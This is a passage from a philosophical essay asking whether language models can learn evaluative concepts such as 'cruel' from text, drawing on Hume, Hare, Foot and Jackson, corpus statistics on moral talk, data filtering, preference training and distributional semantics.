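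McDowell's doubt concerns patterns of the first kind, the only ones the outsider can look for under the vocabulary restriction. There are many other facts about how people use evaluative words. Writers who call an act cruel also tend to call it heartless, deny that the victim deserved it, and say that the person responsible should be ashamed. These facts relate evaluative words to one another, and they would hold even if cruel acts had no non-evaluative feature in common.

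Someone could restate the sceptical premise in the second sense, as the claim that nobody can learn evaluative concepts from facts about how people use evaluative words. That claim is far stronger and needs its own argument. A child's evidence about what other people value also consists largely of what they say and do, although she can draw on her own reactions too.

The two levels differ, however, and the difference shows when people disagree. In a Victorian symposium on "is" and "ought", which the Aristotelian Society republished in 2015, Henry Sidgwick allowed that a psychologist can classify moral judgements and investigate their causes, as with any other facts about minds. But he argued that one fact cannot be inconsistent with another. If A judges that all gambling is wrong and B judges that some gambling is right, their judgements conflict, but the fact that A holds one view is consistent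 with the fact that B holds the other. From the psychologist's point of view, the question of which of them is right doesn't arise. Sidgwick concluded that trying to reduce duty to fact in this way "eviscerates" ethical thought.

"It was cruel" and "It was not cruel" contradict each other if they are about the same act, but there is no contradiction in reporting that one writer wrote the first and another wrote the second. Likewise, a complete table of which words occur where in a corpus would record the writers' disagreements without containing a contradiction.

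### Where the border runs

"Cruel" and "eleven words long" are easy to classify, but many expressions are not. Instead of a definition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a long list of purely descriptive terms, which comes from Frank Jackson. The list contains the terms that people would generally put on the "is" side of the distinction between "is" and "ought", and all other terms are evaluative. "Cruel" is not on the list because it evaluates, even if it also describes. Jackson accepted that some terms may be borderline, and his example was "honest". Calling a witness honest may only mean that she tells people what she believes, while calling a job applicant honest normally means recommending her.

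Brandom (2006), in *Jackson—Week 6*, a set of course notes, tests the list with an imaginary law under which people may describe a candidate but not evaluate her. He asks whether they could say that she is honest, that she is reliable, that she usually does what she says she will do, or that she is a junkie or a Republican. Knives raise the same difficulty. "Sharp" surely describes a knife, but it is harder to say whether "expensive" and "badly designed" do. If "a good knife" meant only a knife that cuts smoothly, keeps its edge and sits comfortably in the hand, even "good" would seem to describe it.

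Brandom objects that Jackson lists some clear cases of descriptive language, says that things like them also count, and is willing to leave out anything suspect, but never explains what the clear cases have in common. It is also hard to define descriptive words by their use in describing, since perhaps every word can be used to describe and none can be used only to describe.

Peter Geach illustrated a related difficulty with the verb "macarize", which means to call someone happy. A philosopher could claim that people who say "He is happy" are macarizing him rather than describing him. The same argument would work for any word. Geach answered it by asking whether the words can also occur in an "if" clause, where nobody is performing the act. If they can, they have content that may be true or false. Brandom agrees that this defeats the argument, but he observes that moral sentences pass the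 test as well. For example, "If it was cruel of the guard to mock the boy, he owes him an apology" is good English. By Geach's test, then, the memoir's sentence already describes the guard.

Many philosophers would welcome that result. In a commentary on Sidgwick's paper, Jackson argues that anyone who believes in moral properties should regard what ought to be as part of what is. On this view, saying that murder is wrong makes a claim about murder, just as saying that murder is increasing does. Evaluating something would then be one way of describing it.

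Roberts prefers to contrast "evaluative" with "non-evaluative", because a contrast with "descriptive" makes it hard to see that an evaluation might also be a description. Roberts also finds it odd to call features of the world descriptive, since it is language that describes. "Natural" is no better, because evaluative properties might turn out to be natural. "Non-evaluative" avoids these problems, and everything is either evaluative or non-evaluative, but the contrast doesn't settle which of the two "honest" is.

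If evaluating is a way of describing, then a corpus full of condemnations is, in one sense, descriptive. But that doesn't support the claim that language models cannot learn evaluative concepts. In this sense, "It was cruel of the guard" is one of the descriptions a model learns from, and McDowell never denied that people can learn about cruelty from descriptions of acts as cruel.

Other philosophers would count more language as evaluative. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, argues that many concepts are evaluative and that evaluation includes more than thin positive and negative stances. On this view, a curator who calls a chair elegant merely to distinguish it from the chairs next to it might still be evaluating it, even without approving or disapproving of it. Some terms that look scientific also express an evaluation. Sidgwick suspected that writers on society who spoke of "social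 welfare" or "social health" had already judged these states to be good, and so had included an ethical notion in what they presented as a scientific one.

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare advised people who are arguing about what to do to state the facts as factually as they can. He did not ask them to avoid every word that might have an evaluative meaning, because evaluative meaning "pervades our language" and the task would be "well-nigh impossible". Someone who tried to assemble a purely descriptive corpus would face that task on an enormous scale. They would have to decide whether words such as "weed", "damage", "junk food" and "healthy" are evaluative, and a different editor would probably decide differently. The memoir's sentence is still evaluative, however one classifies "honest".

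### Evaluative words at second hand

Writers can also use evaluative words in inverted commas, as the historian did with "blasphemous". In a passage that Rønnow-Rasmussen quotes, Hare imagines someone who says "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos" and means only that a call is necessary to conform to a standard that people accept. The speaker is not telling anyone to do anything. "Good" can similarly mean "what they call good". Hare thought that people could start using words this way gradually, as those with very stable standards treat their value judgements more and more as descriptions, until the standard is "ossified". He distinguished the inverted-commas use from a conventional use, in which a speaker commends something merely because everyone else does.

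Rønnow-Rasmussen interprets Hare's inverted-commas speaker as asserting something where an ordinary speaker would be prescribing, though Hare never says this explicitly. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds it hard to see how someone could move gradually from prescribing to asserting, since a person seems to be doing either one or the other. He also doubts that stable standards alone would cause anyone to lose the accompanying desire. For example, a woman who has believed for forty years that one ought to visit the bereaved may want her son to do it as much as ever.

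Hare's sentence has no inverted commas around "ought". A mother giving her son an order and a mother wearily explaining the neighbours' expectations could write exactly the same words, the first to prescribe and the second to report. The surrounding text often shows whether the writer is prescribing or reporting, for instance if the next sentence is "It's all nonsense, of course."

Quotation marks can show that a writer is distancing herself from a word, but they do not always make the text neutral. The University of Sussex's *Scare Quotes*, a guide to punctuation, explains that a writer who puts a term in scare quotes disclaims responsibility for it and very often also suggests disapproval. If the memoir had referred to the guard's "kind" treatment of the boy, its writer would have been refusing to call the treatment kind and condemning the guard for it. A model that learned only that "kind"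 occurs near "guard" would have learned the opposite of what she meant.

Direct quotation repeats the original sentence word for word, as in "The sergeant said, 'It was cruel of the guard to mock the frightened boy.'" A reporter who writes this takes no position on the guard, so both her act and the content of her sentence as a whole are descriptive. But if her report is accurate, the sergeant did condemn the guard, and her sentence preserves the words he used. A neutral newspaper can therefore contain a great deal of other people's praise and blame.

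A few words can also turn a report into a verdict. Brandom considers the statement that someone believes killing is morally wrong and that her belief is true. The first half seems to describe the believer and the second her belief, but anyone who asserts both has accepted that killing is wrong. The only way around this that he sees is to say that "true" isn't descriptive when applied to something non-descriptive, which he calls a tough line to take. Similarly, "Most readers called the guard cruel, and they were right" condemns the guard as firmly as the memoir did.

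### From "they call it cruel" to "cruel"

Could someone who had read only reports of other people's evaluations come to understand what cruelty is? In one report, most readers called a guard cruel. In another, villagers blamed a nurse for snapping at a patient, then forgave her when they learned that she had not slept for two days. The writers never praise or blame anyone themselves.

Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" may seem to rule it out, because every sentence in this library is a report. No matter how many readers called the guard cruel, it does not follow that he was.

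The same is true of words that nobody considers evaluative. If every witness called the car red, it does not follow that the car was red, because they may all have seen it under an orange street lamp. Yet children learn the word "red" from people who call things red. They mainly acquire abilities, such as picking out new red things and noticing when bad light has misled someone. They don't deduce these abilities from a list of what people have said, so they can learn the word even though such a list entails nothing about the colour of any car.

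Understanding "cruel" also involves being able to apply the word to new cases, recognize reasons for or against applying it, and tell what would excuse the person responsible. The library contains evidence about all of these. For example, a reader could learn from the story of the nurse that exhaustion counts as an excuse. If that reader later hears about a guard who mocked a boy and judges that he was cruel, she bases her verdict on what the guard did rather than deducing it from the fact that other people have called other guards cruel.

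Some philosophers defend the broader principle that no inference from purely non-evaluative premises to an evaluative conclusion is reasonable, whether or not it is deductive. This principle doesn't rule out the learner's inferences from what she reads, because their conclusions are non-evaluative too. She infers that English speakers use "cruel" in a certain way and accept certain excuses, which is a fact about English speakers. The meaning of a word, which she infers from reports of its usage, is also a non-evaluative fact.

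Jackson makes a similar point against Sidgwick. Ethical words could have had different meanings, since people might have used "morally good" for square things and "square" for morally good ones. Something must therefore give the words their actual meanings, and Jackson thinks the explanation will draw on facts about when people use them. For moral beliefs, it will draw on what prompts them, what people infer from them, and what they lead people to do. Facts about A's and B's judgements on gambling do not conflict with one another, but such facts can help determine what "wrong" means. Once the word has that meaning, what A says does conflict with what B says. Jackson does not claim that all the relevant facts can be found in text, since some concern what people do after making a judgement.

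Philippa Foot attacked the gap itself, and used a thick term to do so. She argued that anyone who accepts the first of these sentences cannot consistently deny the second:

1. This act causes offence by indicating lack of respect.
2. This act is rude.

If the first sentence is descriptive and the second is evaluative, Foot has derived an evaluation from a description. A common reply, modelled on one of Hare's, uses "lewd", a thick term that many people reject. If "rude" follows in Foot's example, then "This is an overt sexual display" should imply that the display is lewd, and therefore bad in some way. But a person can accept that something is an overt sexual display without condemning it, and might call it "lewd" only in scare quotes. Foot's defenders can answer that a word can be true of something even if a speaker is reluctant to use it, just as dried plums are prunes even when the person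 eating them hates the word "prune".

The dispute over "rude" is about what follows for people who already understand the word. Someone who had never come across the word could not tell whether Foot's inference was good.

A more serious worry about the library is that its reader might acquire only the inverted-commas concept. She would understand "cruel" as "what they call cruel" and would never use it to judge anything herself. She would then have to treat a unanimous verdict as final, because there would be no difference between being cruel and being called cruel by everyone. But people do not use the word that way, as the library's own reports would show. Some would describe reformers who told entire towns that a customary punishment was cruel, and townspeople who later agreed that it had been cruel all along. A reader who took "cruel" to mean "what most people call cruel" could not make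 sense of either group.

She could correct this mistake and still fall short of what Hare required. In his view, a speaker who uses "good" correctly, outside inverted commas, uses it to commend. A reader might be able to tell which punishments the reformers would condemn, and give their reasons, without ever condemning one herself. Further reports would not necessarily change that because, if Hare is right, she lacks a practice of her own rather than evidence.

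## How much evaluation do training data contain?

Real corpora contain first-hand praise and blame as well as reports of other people's evaluations. Whether web text is "saturated" with evaluation depends on what one counts. "This kettle is excellent" is a non-moral evaluation of a product. "Tax evasion is wrong" is a moral evaluation, but it blames nobody in particular. "You were cruel to her" blames a person, and "You were cruel to her, because you knew she was frightened" adds a reason. A corpus could contain many product evaluations and very few of the other kinds.

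### What kinds of page a corpus contains

Companies rarely publish the data they train language models on. *OLMo* (2024) notes that even developers who release a model often keep its training data private. Figures on training data therefore come mainly from open projects, which take most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text by topic and format. They defined 24 formats, had a large language model assign one to each page in a sample, and trained a much smaller model on those labels to classify the whole corpus. The small model agreed with the large one on about 92% of the pages where the large one was confident.

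Personal blogs were the largest format, at 22.9% of the corpus. Product pages made up 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, and comment sections and discussion forums 8.3%. Another 6.6% was nonfiction by professional writers, such as editorials, essays and obituaries. User reviews, perhaps the most obvious example of evaluative text, made up only 1.9%. Advice appears in several categories, including tutorials (3.6%) and question-and-answer forums (0.8%). Encyclopedia-style articles made up 3.6% and academic writing 2.7%.

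Blogs, comment sections, professional nonfiction and reviews together make up about 40% of the corpus, and people often use these formats to give opinions. This figure doesn't measure how much of the text is evaluative, because a blogger may spend several paragraphs describing a train timetable, while a product page, which is outside the 40%, normally praises the product. Each page also gets only one label, so a recipe followed by a long argument about whether it disrespects Italian cooking might count as a tutorial.

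The topics give a rough idea of where moral evaluation might be. Politics made up 7.9% of the corpus, religion and social life 4.8% each, and crime and law 3.1%. Together they make up about a fifth of the text, though again nobody has shown that this much of it is moral evaluation.

### How often people evaluate

Counting sentences is more informative than counting pages. *A Corpus for Sentence-Level Subjectivity Detection on English News Articles* (Antici, Galassi and colleagues, 2024) labels 411 sentences as subjective and 638 as objective, so 39% are subjective. The sentences come from articles on controversial topics, where one would expect a high figure. But annotators classed 44% of the sentences in an older news collection as subjective, even though its compilers had removed the editorials and reviews.

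These percentages are for subjective sentences, which need not be evaluative. Work in this tradition also counts speculation as subjective, so "Maybe the minister will resign" can fall into the same class as "The minister behaved disgracefully." A sentence that neutrally quotes an insult may count as objective. The counts still show that ordinary news contains much besides plain statements of fact.

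Other studies measure how pleasant people find words. Dodds, Clark and Desu (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, used people's ratings of 100,000 words from 24 corpora in ten languages. The ratings leaned positive in every language, almost regardless of how often people use the words. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, had already found the same for more than 10,000 common English words.

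This is good evidence that the vocabulary of a corpus is not emotionally neutral to its readers, but it does not measure how often writers evaluate anything. People might rate "sunshine" as very pleasant, but "The sunshine lasted until four" only describes the weather. "It was not a good film" contains a pleasant word but is a negative evaluation.

#### Moral talk

Explicitly moral talk seems to be much rarer than evaluation in general, and rarer than people think. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) asked 581 people how much of their conversation touches on morality. Their estimates averaged 21.5% across several ways of asking. The researchers then analysed short snippets of sound that an app had recorded through the day for 542 other people in the United States. At least three trained annotators read each of the 50,961 transcripts, and only 4.7%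 had moral content. Most of these (3.9% of all transcripts) fell under one of five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The other 0.8% used only thin terms such as "wrong" or "ought".

In a third study, they trained a classifier on about 7,000 hand-labelled Facebook posts and ran it on 111,886 private posts. It found moral language in 2.2% of them. This figure is less certain than the one for speech, because the annotators agreed only moderately about which posts contained moral language.

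The annotators' idea of moral content was broad in some ways. Their examples include "I love you too sweet pea", under care, and "Ew. That looks disgusting", under degradation, neither of which is obviously a moral judgement. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* acknowledges a similar problem in conversations between children and their caretakers, where the sentences classed under purity were mainly about physical dirt.

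In other ways the count may be too low. *Conversation Analysis and genre theory* lists compliments, reproaches, proverbs, complaints and gossip among the forms in which people communicate respect and disrespect. Many of these don't require moral words. "He was late again, and she'd been standing in the rain for an hour" is a complaint about him, but an annotator reading a transcript without the speaker's tone could take it for a plain report.

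It is also uncertain how far the numbers apply to the web. The people who wore the recorder included cancer patients and their partners, recently separated adults and pensioners, all in one country. Talk at home is mostly about practical matters, whereas people who write for strangers often want to persuade them. Atari and colleagues suggest that platforms such as Twitter may exaggerate moral rhetoric. Researchers have built large labelled collections from such platforms, but *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the compilers selected particular topics. The tweets are about subjects such as hate speech and #MeToo, and the Reddit comments come from 12 forums on politics and everyday moral life. The share of moral posts in these collections therefore doesn't show the share on the web as a whole.

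Even if moral passages were very rare in the training data, a language model would still learn from a great deal of moral text. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from 4.51 trillion tokens of web pages, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). If one token in a thousand belonged to a moral passage, that would be 4.5 billion tokens of moral text, about as much as 30,000 long novels. The number and variety of examples may matter more for learning than their proportion, which the word "saturated" emphasizes.

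#### Reasons and blame

A passage can contain moral words without making a moral argument. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) studied what they call moralizations, in which a writer appeals to a moral value to support a demand. For example, a writer might say that everyone should stop eating meat because it makes animals suffer needlessly. The researchers compiled a dictionary of 3,000 words that can indicate morality, such as "freedom" and "guilt", and used it to find German passages in parliamentary debates, letters to the editor, court reports, Wikipedia discussions and three other genres. Two annotators then decided whether each passage moralized.

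In most of the data, 18% of the passages contained moralizations. In the test portion, where three experts reread the passages that earlier annotators had classed as neutral, the share was 45%. Both portions contained the same kind of material, so the gap comes mainly from how carefully people looked. In a separate comparison on 150 passages, student assistants found moralizations in 23–24% of them, experts in 38% and language models in 59%. These differences make it hard to give a single figure for how much moral argument a corpus contains.

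Becker and colleagues conclude that writers often use moral terms descriptively. Their example is a report that researchers collected data on child poverty, which contains a moral word but condemns nobody. This supports the distinction between a text's content and the act its writer performs. But passages they classify as neutral can still be evaluative, because they count a passage as a moralization only if it contains or implies a demand. A historian who calls a dead king cruel evaluates him without obviously demanding anything.

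About half of the demands (47%) were implicit. For example, a writer might observe that women still earn less than men, although the constitution guarantees equality. She has given a reason for equal pay without using "should" or "because", so counting those words would miss her argument.

Praise and blame of particular people are harder to measure. Atari and colleagues count moral content whether or not it is about anyone. Becker and colleagues record the people involved, and find that passages mention those who would benefit from a demand far more often than those who would lose by it. They infer that moralizations tend to stress good outcomes more than blame. This is weak evidence about blame, because someone who demands a minister's resignation may blame the minister in every sentence and never mention who benefits. Reviews, obituaries, court reports and comment threads all contain verdicts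 on people, so the number in a corpus must be large, but the proportion is unknown.

### What filtering does

Nobody trains a model on raw web pages. Developers remove spam and duplicates, and then usually prefer pages that an automatic classifier rates as high in quality. Wettig and colleagues measured how two such classifiers change the mix of formats. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, by imitating the ratings of a larger language model. DCLM-fasttext looks for pages that resemble a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The figures are percentages of the text:

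| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Professional nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

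Quality filters do not always replace opinion with fact. FineWeb-Edu removes most of the reviews and quadruples the share of encyclopedia-style articles, but it also doubles the share of essays, editorials and similar nonfiction. As a result, the combined share of the four formats in the top rows falls only from about 40% to 35%. With DCLM-fasttext, it rises to 51%.

The filters probably change the kind of evaluation more than the amount. FineWeb-Edu's filter raises religion's share of the text from 4.8% to 8.1% and reduces the share of social life, which covers family, friends and relationships, from 4.8% to 1.3%. The filtered text would therefore contain more theology and fewer complaints about relatives. This could affect how well a model learns a word like "tactless", which people use more often to describe relatives than doctrines.

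Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition, removed 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The developers then scored each page with a classifier trained on chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, as examples of good text. They discarded low-scoring pages, repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times, and increased the share of pages about science and software. None of these steps tests whether a page is evaluative, so clear explanations of why slavery was wrong and of how tides work could both score well.

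Filters against toxic text can remove blame more directly. Olmo 3's developers blocked web addresses known for spam or adult content, which probably has little effect on moral language elsewhere. A filter that scores wording is more likely to remove "You should be ashamed of yourself", even where the person deserved it. It might also remove an article that quotes racist abuse in order to condemn it. Such a filter would keep calm disapproval, so the model would learn from text that is more polite than the web as a whole.

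### Code, mathematics and text written by models

Developers now mix more code and mathematics into training data. The older corpus C4 is entirely web text, with no separate portion of either. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares C4 with the training mixtures of three newer open models. Code and mathematics together make up 7.4% of the text for Marin, about 10.5% for Olmo 3 and 15% for SmolLM3.

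The same trend appears between two generations of one model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that more than 95% of the training text for OLMo 2 came from the web. For Olmo 3, web pages make up 76.1%, scientific and other academic documents 13.6%, and code 6.9%. Yet the amount of web text rose from 3.7 to 4.5 trillion tokens because the whole corpus grew. Some of that increase comes from repeating the same pages. Evaluative text is now a smaller share of the corpus, but there is no sign that code has replaced it.

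Code contains some evaluation too. A programmer who leaves the comment "ugly hack, sorry" is evaluating her own work. But proofs and programs contain very little about how people treat one another.

The change is much greater in midtraining, a short stage after the main run in which the model reads selected material. For Olmo 3, this stage used about 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the size of the main corpus. *Olmo 3* reports that some 58% of these tokens came from sources labelled synthetic, meaning that models wrote or rewrote much of the text. Ordinary web pages supplied 27.5%, and mathematics and code supplied about 20% each.

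Rewriting text can remove evaluation from it. For one of the synthetic sources, a language model turned posts and comments from Reddit forums on academic subjects into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the midtraining text. If a commenter had called another's theory of the Roman economy idiotic and then given the right figures, the resulting question would be more likely to include the figures than the insult.

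Other synthetic text adds technical evaluation. Olmo 3's midtraining data include worked reasoning about math problems and faulty programs, with notes on common pitfalls and how to check an answer. A sentence such as "This approach fails, because the list may be empty" presents something as bad and gives a reason. So the share of stated reasons might rise at this stage while moral evaluation and blame become less common.

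### Sample answers

After this, developers train the model on prompts paired with suitable answers, and some of these pairs can be about morality. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (2026) combines three existing collections of moral judgements and converts their 421,662 items into instructions with responses, which developers can add to this stage of training. The material is mostly in English and covers only normative ethics and Moral Foundations Theory. The reported training results come from one family of models, with a single run for each setting, so they do not show how much such data would affect a large model.

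A sample answer is text for the model to predict, like a web page, but a developer has chosen it as an example of how to reply. If the answer says that reading a partner's messages is a breach of trust, it is evaluative, and someone has also judged it a good reply.

Two studies suggest that models get much of their moral material from the main corpus. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) examined OLMo 2's moral answers with a tool that finds training documents associated with a model's output. For English, web text dominated the results. The much smaller later-stage data contained explanations that looked more like the model's own justifications, but the paper notes that this similarity may reflect where the model learned how to explain its answers rather than where it learned about morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that base models already represent the five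 moral foundations separately, and that later training strengthens or weakens these patterns without creating them.

That paper attributes the patterns to next-token prediction on natural language alone. This would be too strong for a model built like Olmo 3, whose base model is trained on sample instructions and answers during midtraining. The base model therefore learns from examples its developer chose as well as from the web, although the word "base" suggests only the web.

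### Verdicts on answers

The rankings, or preference data, come after the sample answers. In these, a judge (a person or another model) has preferred one answer to another. Suppose a user writes that a colleague with a stammer is leaving, and asks for a joke to tell at his party. Answer A is a joke that imitates the stammer. Answer B is a joke about the colleague's terrible coffee, with a remark that he might not enjoy hearing his speech mocked in front of everyone. The judge prefers B, and the record contains the request, both answers and a label showing which one was preferred.

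The label is a verdict on something the learner wrote, or on an answer it could have given to the same request. It has hardly any content beyond "this one rather than that one". It is not a sentence about the world, and the record contains no statement that A is cruel. In the terms used for text, choosing B is an evaluative act. Answer B also contains an evaluative remark, but choosing an answer that only told the coffee joke would have been evaluative too.

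One common method, direct preference optimization, turns the label into a change in the model without any further words. Olmo 3's developers used it as one stage of training. Let P(A) and P(B) be the probabilities that the model gives to the two complete answers, and let P₀(A) and P₀(B) be the probabilities from a frozen copy made before this stage began. The training procedure computes

m = [ln P(B) − ln P₀(B)] − [ln P(A) − ln P₀(A)]

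and then the loss

L = −ln (1 / (1 + e^(−βm))),

where β is a constant that the developers choose. The quantity m measures how far the model has moved towards B and away from A since the stage began. At the start it is 0, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that training raises ln P(B) by 2 and lowers ln P(A) by 3. Then m is 5, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.47. Lowering the loss therefore makes the model more likely to give answers like B, relative to answers like A.

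A preference label marks one of two replies as better, but next-token prediction doesn't rank the sentences a model learns from. If one web page contains "It was cruel to mock him" and another contains "He deserved it, the freak", training makes the model more likely to produce each sentence in a similar context. Training favors neither sentence unless developers have filtered or repeated some of the pages.

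Developers can also write principles for the judge to follow, such as "Prefer the answer that does not humiliate anyone." This sentence is evaluative on any ordinary reading, since it gives a standard for preferring one answer to another. But the learner is not necessarily trained on it. If the principle appears only in the judge's instructions, the learner receives only a label, just as if a person had chosen B without explanation. If developers also train the learner on the principles themselves, or on criticisms of its answers that cite them, it learns from evaluative sentences and the reasons for them in the same way as it learns from any other text.

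Many preference labels have nothing to do with morality, and Spizzirri pointed out that a ranking alone does not show the judge's reasons. To tell a cruel answer from one that is merely too long or gets a sum wrong, the model has to rely on differences between the answers and on what it has already learned from text in which people call things cruel, too long or incorrect.

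## How can word patterns carry praise and blame?

A model that learns only from text can learn the difference between praise and blame only if the two produce different word patterns. Linguists usually approach such patterns through the distributional idea that words with similar meanings tend to occur near similar words. "Doctor" and "surgeon" both occur near "patient" and "hospital", for example, while "carpenter" mostly occurs near other words. *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) quotes the linguist Zellig Harris's statement of the idea: "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

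People often cite Harris together with J. R. Firth, but *What company do words keep?* (2022) points out that they had different views of language. Firth counted the situation in which people speak as part of a word's context, whereas Harris counted only the language itself. A corpus contains all the context Harris counted, but only as much of the situation as the writers mention.

The distributional idea is that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, and that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Opposites are a problem for the second claim. A film, a meal or a night's sleep can be good or bad, so "good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (2021) gives the example of "hate" and "love", which have opposite meanings but both concern emotion. A learner who knew that "good" and "bad" both apply to films and meals, but could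 not tell them apart, would miss the evaluation they express.

Some invented counts show how this happens. Suppose that "good" and "bad" occur near five other words this often:

| | film | meal | weather | recommend | refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 50 | 40 | 30 | 12 | 1 |
| bad | 45 | 38 | 33 | 1 | 10 |

A common measure of how alike two such rows x and y are is their cosine similarity,

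cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ²),

which is 1 if the rows have the same proportions and 0 if the words share no contexts. For these two rows it is 0.98, so "good" and "bad" look like near-synonyms. If we use only the columns for "recommend" and "refund", it falls to 0.18. The counts do contain the difference between praise and criticism, but the larger numbers for films, meals and weather hide it.

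*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that researchers still find this problem when they apply this kind of measure to the embeddings of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. To look for opposition more directly, Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, took 1,000 pairs of each of five kinds, including opposites and synonyms, and put each pair into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". They then trained a simple classifier to identify the kind of pair from a model's internal activity.

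With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, the classifier recognized 98% of the opposites at the best layer, and 74% of the synonyms. Guessing would give 20%. With GPT-2, which is much smaller and older, the figures were 73% and 54%. Opposites were the easiest relation to recognize in all three models that Diera and Scherp tested, so a model can represent the difference between two words that appear in similar contexts. But the classifier learned from labelled pairs, and many opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", are not evaluative. A model could also represent "good" and "bad" as opposites without representing which of them is praise.

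### "And" and "but"

Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown (1997), in *Predicting the Semantic Orientation of Adjectives*, used a pattern that separates many opposites. "And" tends to join two favourable adjectives or two unfavourable ones, while "but" tends to join a favourable adjective to an unfavourable one. Turney and Littman (2003), in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, repeat the earlier paper's example of a tax proposal. One can call the proposal "simple and well received" or "simplistic but well received", but "simplistic and well received" sounds wrong. "Simple" and "simplistic" describe nearly the same quality and could easily occur in discussions of the same proposals, but the first is favourable and the second unfavourable, and the choice of conjunction reflects this difference.

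Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown first collected pairs of adjectives joined by conjunctions in 21 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. A statistical model then predicted whether the adjectives in each pair had the same polarity (both favourable or both unfavourable) or opposite polarities. A second program divided the adjectives into two groups, keeping most of the predicted same-polarity pairs together and separating most of the predicted opposites. Finally, the researchers labelled the group with the higher average word frequency as positive, because English writers tend to use positive adjectives more often.

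Suppose a small corpus contains "honest and kind" twelve times, "corrupt and brutal" nine times and "honest but brutal" six times. If "and" joins words from the same group and "but" joins words from different groups, "honest" and "kind" form one group and "corrupt" and "brutal" form the other. No other division into two groups fits all three phrases. Someone who knew no English could work this out, but would not know which group contained the praise. The frequency rule, which treats the more common group as praise, would give the right answer if "honest" and "kind" were more common on average than the other two words.

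Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown had labelled 1,336 adjectives by hand, 657 as positive and 679 as negative. The program's accuracy depended on how many conjunctions the corpus contained for the adjectives in the test, ranging from 78% for 730 adjectives to 92% for 236 that occurred in many conjunctions. For comparison, four people independently labelled a sample of 500 of these adjectives. On average, they thought a positive or negative label was appropriate for 89% of the sample and agreed with the researchers' label for 97% of those.

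Turney and Littman's paper gives some support to the frequency rule. It lists seven pairs of opposed words, with the number of web pages a search engine found for each word. The positive word is more common in six of the pairs. For example, "good" has about 55 million pages and "bad" about 19 million. The exception is "correct", which is slightly rarer than "wrong". But Dodds and colleagues found that how pleasant people find a word hardly depends on its frequency, so the rule may work less well outside adjectives.

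The conjunction rule probably also works less well for nouns. Turney and Littman observe that "love and death" and "the rise and fall of the Roman Empire" sound normal, although each phrase joins a positive noun to a negative one. Even with adjectives, "but" can mark a contrast that has nothing to do with praise, as in "small but heavy".

### The neighbours of "good" and "bad"

Turney and Littman wanted a method that would work for any word. They assumed that a word's polarity tends to match the polarity of the words near it, so they measured how strongly each word was associated with a few "seed" words whose polarity was clear. Their measure of association, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

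PMI(w, s) = log₂ [p(w and s) / (p(w) × p(s))].

With "good" and "bad" as the only seeds, a word's score is PMI(w, "good") − PMI(w, "bad"). The frequency of the word itself cancels out, which leaves

score = log₂ [(near "good" × total "bad") / (near "bad" × total "good")].

Here "near" stands for the number of pages on which the word occurs close to the seed, and "total" for the number of pages that contain the seed. Suppose that "good" occurs on 1,000 pages and "bad" on 500. With invented counts for two other words, the calculation is:

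| Word | Near "good" | Near "bad" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | 80 | 10 | log₂ [(80 × 500) / (10 × 1,000)] = log₂ 4 | +2 |
| brutal | 10 | 40 | log₂ [(10 × 500) / (40 × 1,000)] = log₂ ⅛ | −3 |

The formula includes the totals because "good" is twice as common as "bad" in this collection, so a word with no polarity would occur near "good" about twice as often as near "bad". If "wooden" were near "good" on 20 pages and near "bad" on 10, its score would be log₂ 1, which is 0.

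A word can have a positive score even if it appears near "bad" as often as chance predicts. Suppose the whole collection has 100,000 pages and "honest" is on 2,000 of them. The formula then predicts that, by chance, "honest" would occur near "good" on 20 pages and near "bad" on 10. If "honest" actually occurs near "good" four times as often as predicted and near "bad" exactly as often, its score of +2 comes entirely from the association with "good".

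Turney and Littman used fourteen seed words. The positive ones were "good", "nice", "excellent", "positive", "fortunate", "correct" and "superior", and the negative ones were "bad", "nasty", "poor", "negative", "unfortunate", "wrong" and "inferior". To score a word, they added up its associations with the positive seeds and subtracted its associations with the negative ones. They calculated these associations using counts from AltaVista, a search engine that could find pages on which two words occurred within ten words of each other. It covered about 350 million English pages, or roughly 100 billion words.

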